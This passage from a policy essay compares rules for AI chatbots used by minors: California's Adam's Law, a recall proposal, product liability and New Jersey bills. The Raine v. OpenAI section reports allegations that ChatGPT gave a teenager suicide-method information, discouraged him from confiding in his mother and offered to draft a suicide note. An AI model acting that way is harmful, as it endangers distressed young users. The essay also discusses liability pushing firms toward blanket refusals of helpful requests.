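### California's risk assessments and audits

California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, applies much of this approach to companion chatbots. The final text requires an operator to write a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot (CalMatters, 2026). The assessment covers four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests, cite the public benchmarks it consulted, and explain why if it relied only on those benchmarks. It must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

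Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must get an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before launch if the chatbot launches later, and another every two years. They also need an additional audit before releasing a major update that raises the risk to children. The auditor checks whether the company has suitable policies and follows them. The state attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause. The full report stays confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary.

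Startups had complained about the cost of audits, and the final version of Adam's Law largely addresses this by exempting operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audit requirement until 2032. These operators must still complete the risk assessment. The exemption is generous, since a companion app could have millions of teenage users long before it earned that much.

Legislators also weakened the bill by removing a general duty to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of these harms to minors. That duty would have covered dangers nobody had thought to list. The final law instead requires the assessment and specific safety measures. An operator must look for unlisted risks and reasonably reduce those it identifies, but has no separate duty concerning the ones it misses.

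The law still depends on use in several places. It applies only to companion chatbots, so the old dispute over that definition has to be settled first. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the company designed it for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The exercise in turn 7 could well count as attempted treatment. If so, the company would have to try to prevent it, while a regulated therapy chatbot could offer the same exercise.

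The rule on memory, in contrast, depends on the operator's own findings about risk. Memory is off by default for younger children, but for users aged 16 and 17 the operator can apparently leave it on if it has effective controls. These include preventing the chatbot from recalling earlier conversations on topics that the operator considers especially risky for children. Whether the chatbot can recall the falling-out in turn 5 might therefore depend on whether the operator had identified loneliness as such a topic. An operator that looked harder for risks could end up with a more restricted product than a careless competitor.

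An audit could correct this if the auditor had a standard to judge the company by. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, but a child-safety auditor has no agreed list of conversations that a chatbot must handle well. One company might test only explicit mentions of suicide in new chats, while another might start with algebra and have the simulated student gradually bring up her loneliness. Both could document their tests carefully and follow their own policies. To decide whether either had done enough, the auditor would need a view of how teenagers use the product.

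Audits are still useful despite this objection, because an auditor can discover that a company never ran the tests it described, or that parents can't find the controls. Regulators could also require companies to draw some test conversations from the most common patterns in their usage data, including shifts between roles. The standard would then change as people's habits did, without a legislature having to decide whether the product was a tutor or a friend.

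### Approval and recall

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) goes beyond assessments and audits and proposes treating AI companions as a public-health problem, with approval before launch and recalls for products already on sale. Regulators would consider a product's impact on health, whereas device law depends on whether the maker intends a medical purpose. Before launch, companies would have to show that their products have working guardrails, don't encourage excessive use and don't displace human relationships.

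She also argues that so-called bans on companions for minors are recalls, because a company could return to the market once it made its product safe. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and she thinks the threat of a mandatory recall makes companies test carefully. The threat would also help a company that wanted to make its chatbot less engaging but feared losing users to competitors.

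Bernstein's proposal fits a dedicated companion better than a general assistant. It covers companion features in products such as ChatGPT, but a regulator would first have to identify them. The regulator could order a company to switch off a romantic persona without affecting the algebra. But the sympathy in turn 4 comes from the same model as the algebra and can't be switched off separately. The brief also leaves out therapy, so it would cover the model's role as a friend in turns 4 and 5 but not its role as a therapist in turn 7.

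Approval would also be slow. Showing that a chatbot doesn't displace friendships could take months or years of following its users, while companies replace their models several times a year. Regulators would probably have to approve a product on short-term evidence and watch for problems afterward, which makes recall the more practical half of the proposal.

### Liability and the homework aid

A court hearing an injury claim starts from what happened to a particular person, so it doesn't need to assign the chatbot to a use-case category in advance. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court in Florida decided in 2025 that the Character.AI app was a product for a mother's claims, so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions in its conversations. A missing age check would count as a defect in the app. The wording of a therapy exercise would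 probably count as expression, though a memory function that shapes the wording is harder to classify. Other courts are free to disagree with this early ruling.

Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about his anxiety. They say ChatGPT later gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help with a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody stopped the conversations. The parents blame design choices, including the memory function and ChatGPT's humanlike, agreeable manner, and claim that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger.

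OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that Adam's misuse or unintended use of ChatGPT contributed to his death, that he broke the company's terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A California State Senate press release describes his death as following "coaching by ChatGPT", but this is the wording of supporters of Adam's Law rather than a court's finding.

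Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The words "reasonably foreseeable" make this test broader than the EU AI Act's stated-purpose test, so OpenAI could not end the case by calling ChatGPT a homework aid. The parents could point to OpenAI's figures on emotional conversations as evidence that the company could foresee such conversations, though the best-known figures came out after Adam's death.

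The label might even help the parents, because parents who let a child use a homework aid probably expect it to be safe. OpenAI could reply that an ordinary consumer doesn't expect a study tool to act as a counselor, or that its warnings and terms made the limits clear. So the use matters in court too, but as evidence about expectations and foreseeability. A jury can consider how the use changed over several months, which a classification made before launch cannot reflect.

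The family would still have to prove that the design caused the death. That is difficult when a teenager was already in distress and the company can point to repeated referrals. Coglianese and Crum point out that it can also be unclear whether to blame the model's developer, the company that built the app or someone else. States can also sue, and eight sued OpenAI in October 2026. State suits can seek changes that protect all users, which a family's claim for damages may not achieve.

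### Liability without fault

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill developed by the advocacy groups Consumer Federation of America, Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay, would remove much of this uncertainty. It covers any automated system that generates information in a way that simulates conversation, whether or not the system offers companionship. It declares chatbots to be products and makes providers liable for any injury a chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. Providers would also have to assess their chatbots for risks every month, using metrics set by the attorney general or another regulator.

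New Jersey's A5607 is based on this model. According to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, it covers customer-service and productivity bots as well as general assistants, and applies to both a chatbot's developer and the businesses that make it available. A committee approved the bill 5–1 on October 19, with one abstention, and in mid-November it was awaiting review by a second committee.

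A shop with a help bot would therefore have the same basic duty as OpenAI, although its bot would probably injure far fewer people. An advantage of liability is that the same rule can cover every chatbot, because what each company pays depends on the harm. Nobody has to decide whether an airline's bot becomes a companion when a passenger tells it about a divorce.

But the model bill seems to go beyond ordinary product liability, because its liability clause, read literally, doesn't require a defect. Winters and colleagues compare harmful chatbots to faulty airbags, but an airbag maker is normally liable only if the airbag was defective. Under a clause like theirs, the maker would also be liable if an airbag worked as designed and saved the driver's life but broke a rib. Courts might read a defect requirement into the bill, since it also refers to product liability actions, but legislators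 could avoid the doubt by stating one.

Without that limit, the rule could discourage useful help. Suppose the exercise in turn 7 helped 999 of 1,000 anxious users and made one seriously worse. The company would have to compensate that one user but would earn little or nothing extra from helping the other 999. Its cheapest response might be to refuse all such requests, and perhaps to stop explaining panic attacks too. A liability rule based on defects would let the company argue that the benefits justified the risk.

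According to Giella, another New Jersey bill, A5090, would make generative AI platforms pay $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would give them a defense if they had made reasonable efforts. A court would have to decide what efforts were reasonable for the product, and the answer would surely differ between a bank's help page and an assistant that teenagers talk to at night.

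Any form of liability also comes too late for the first person injured. The prospect of a lawsuit can make companies more careful in advance, but only about harms that someone is likely to notice, trace to the chatbot and prove. A suicide may lead to a lawsuit, but a teenager's gradual withdrawal from her friends probably won't, even if the same thing happens to thousands of others.

### The rules applied to the student's conversation

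| Rule or proposal | Does it cover the assistant? | Effect on the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk tier | If the model passes the compute threshold or the Commission designates it | None directly |
| EU Article 50 | Yes, unless it is obvious that the assistant is an AI | At most a notice by turn 1 |
| Utah's HB 286, if it had passed | If its maker met the user, compute and revenue thresholds | A published plan, which might address turns 4 to 7 |
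| California's Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Probably, as a companion chatbot | Possible limits on memory in turn 5 and the exercise in turn 7 |
| Bernstein's approval and recall | Its companion features | Turns 4 and 5 might be unavailable to minors until the company proved them safe |
| Ordinary product liability | Yes, if courts treat it as a product | No claim, since nothing suggests an injury |
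| New Jersey's A5607 | Yes | No injury claim, but the company might block turn 7 to avoid future ones |

These rules would also affect one another. If the company wrote in a risk assessment that students often confide in its homework app, it could hardly argue in court that nobody could have foreseen turn 4. Adam's Law lets a child sue over actual harm from a breach of the law's main safety measures, though not over a poor risk assessment alone, and a family's lawyers would certainly want to read the assessment. That gives the company a reason to fix the problems it finds, but it may also tempt the company to describe them vaguely, which is a good reason to have an outside auditor compare the assessment with the company's usage data.
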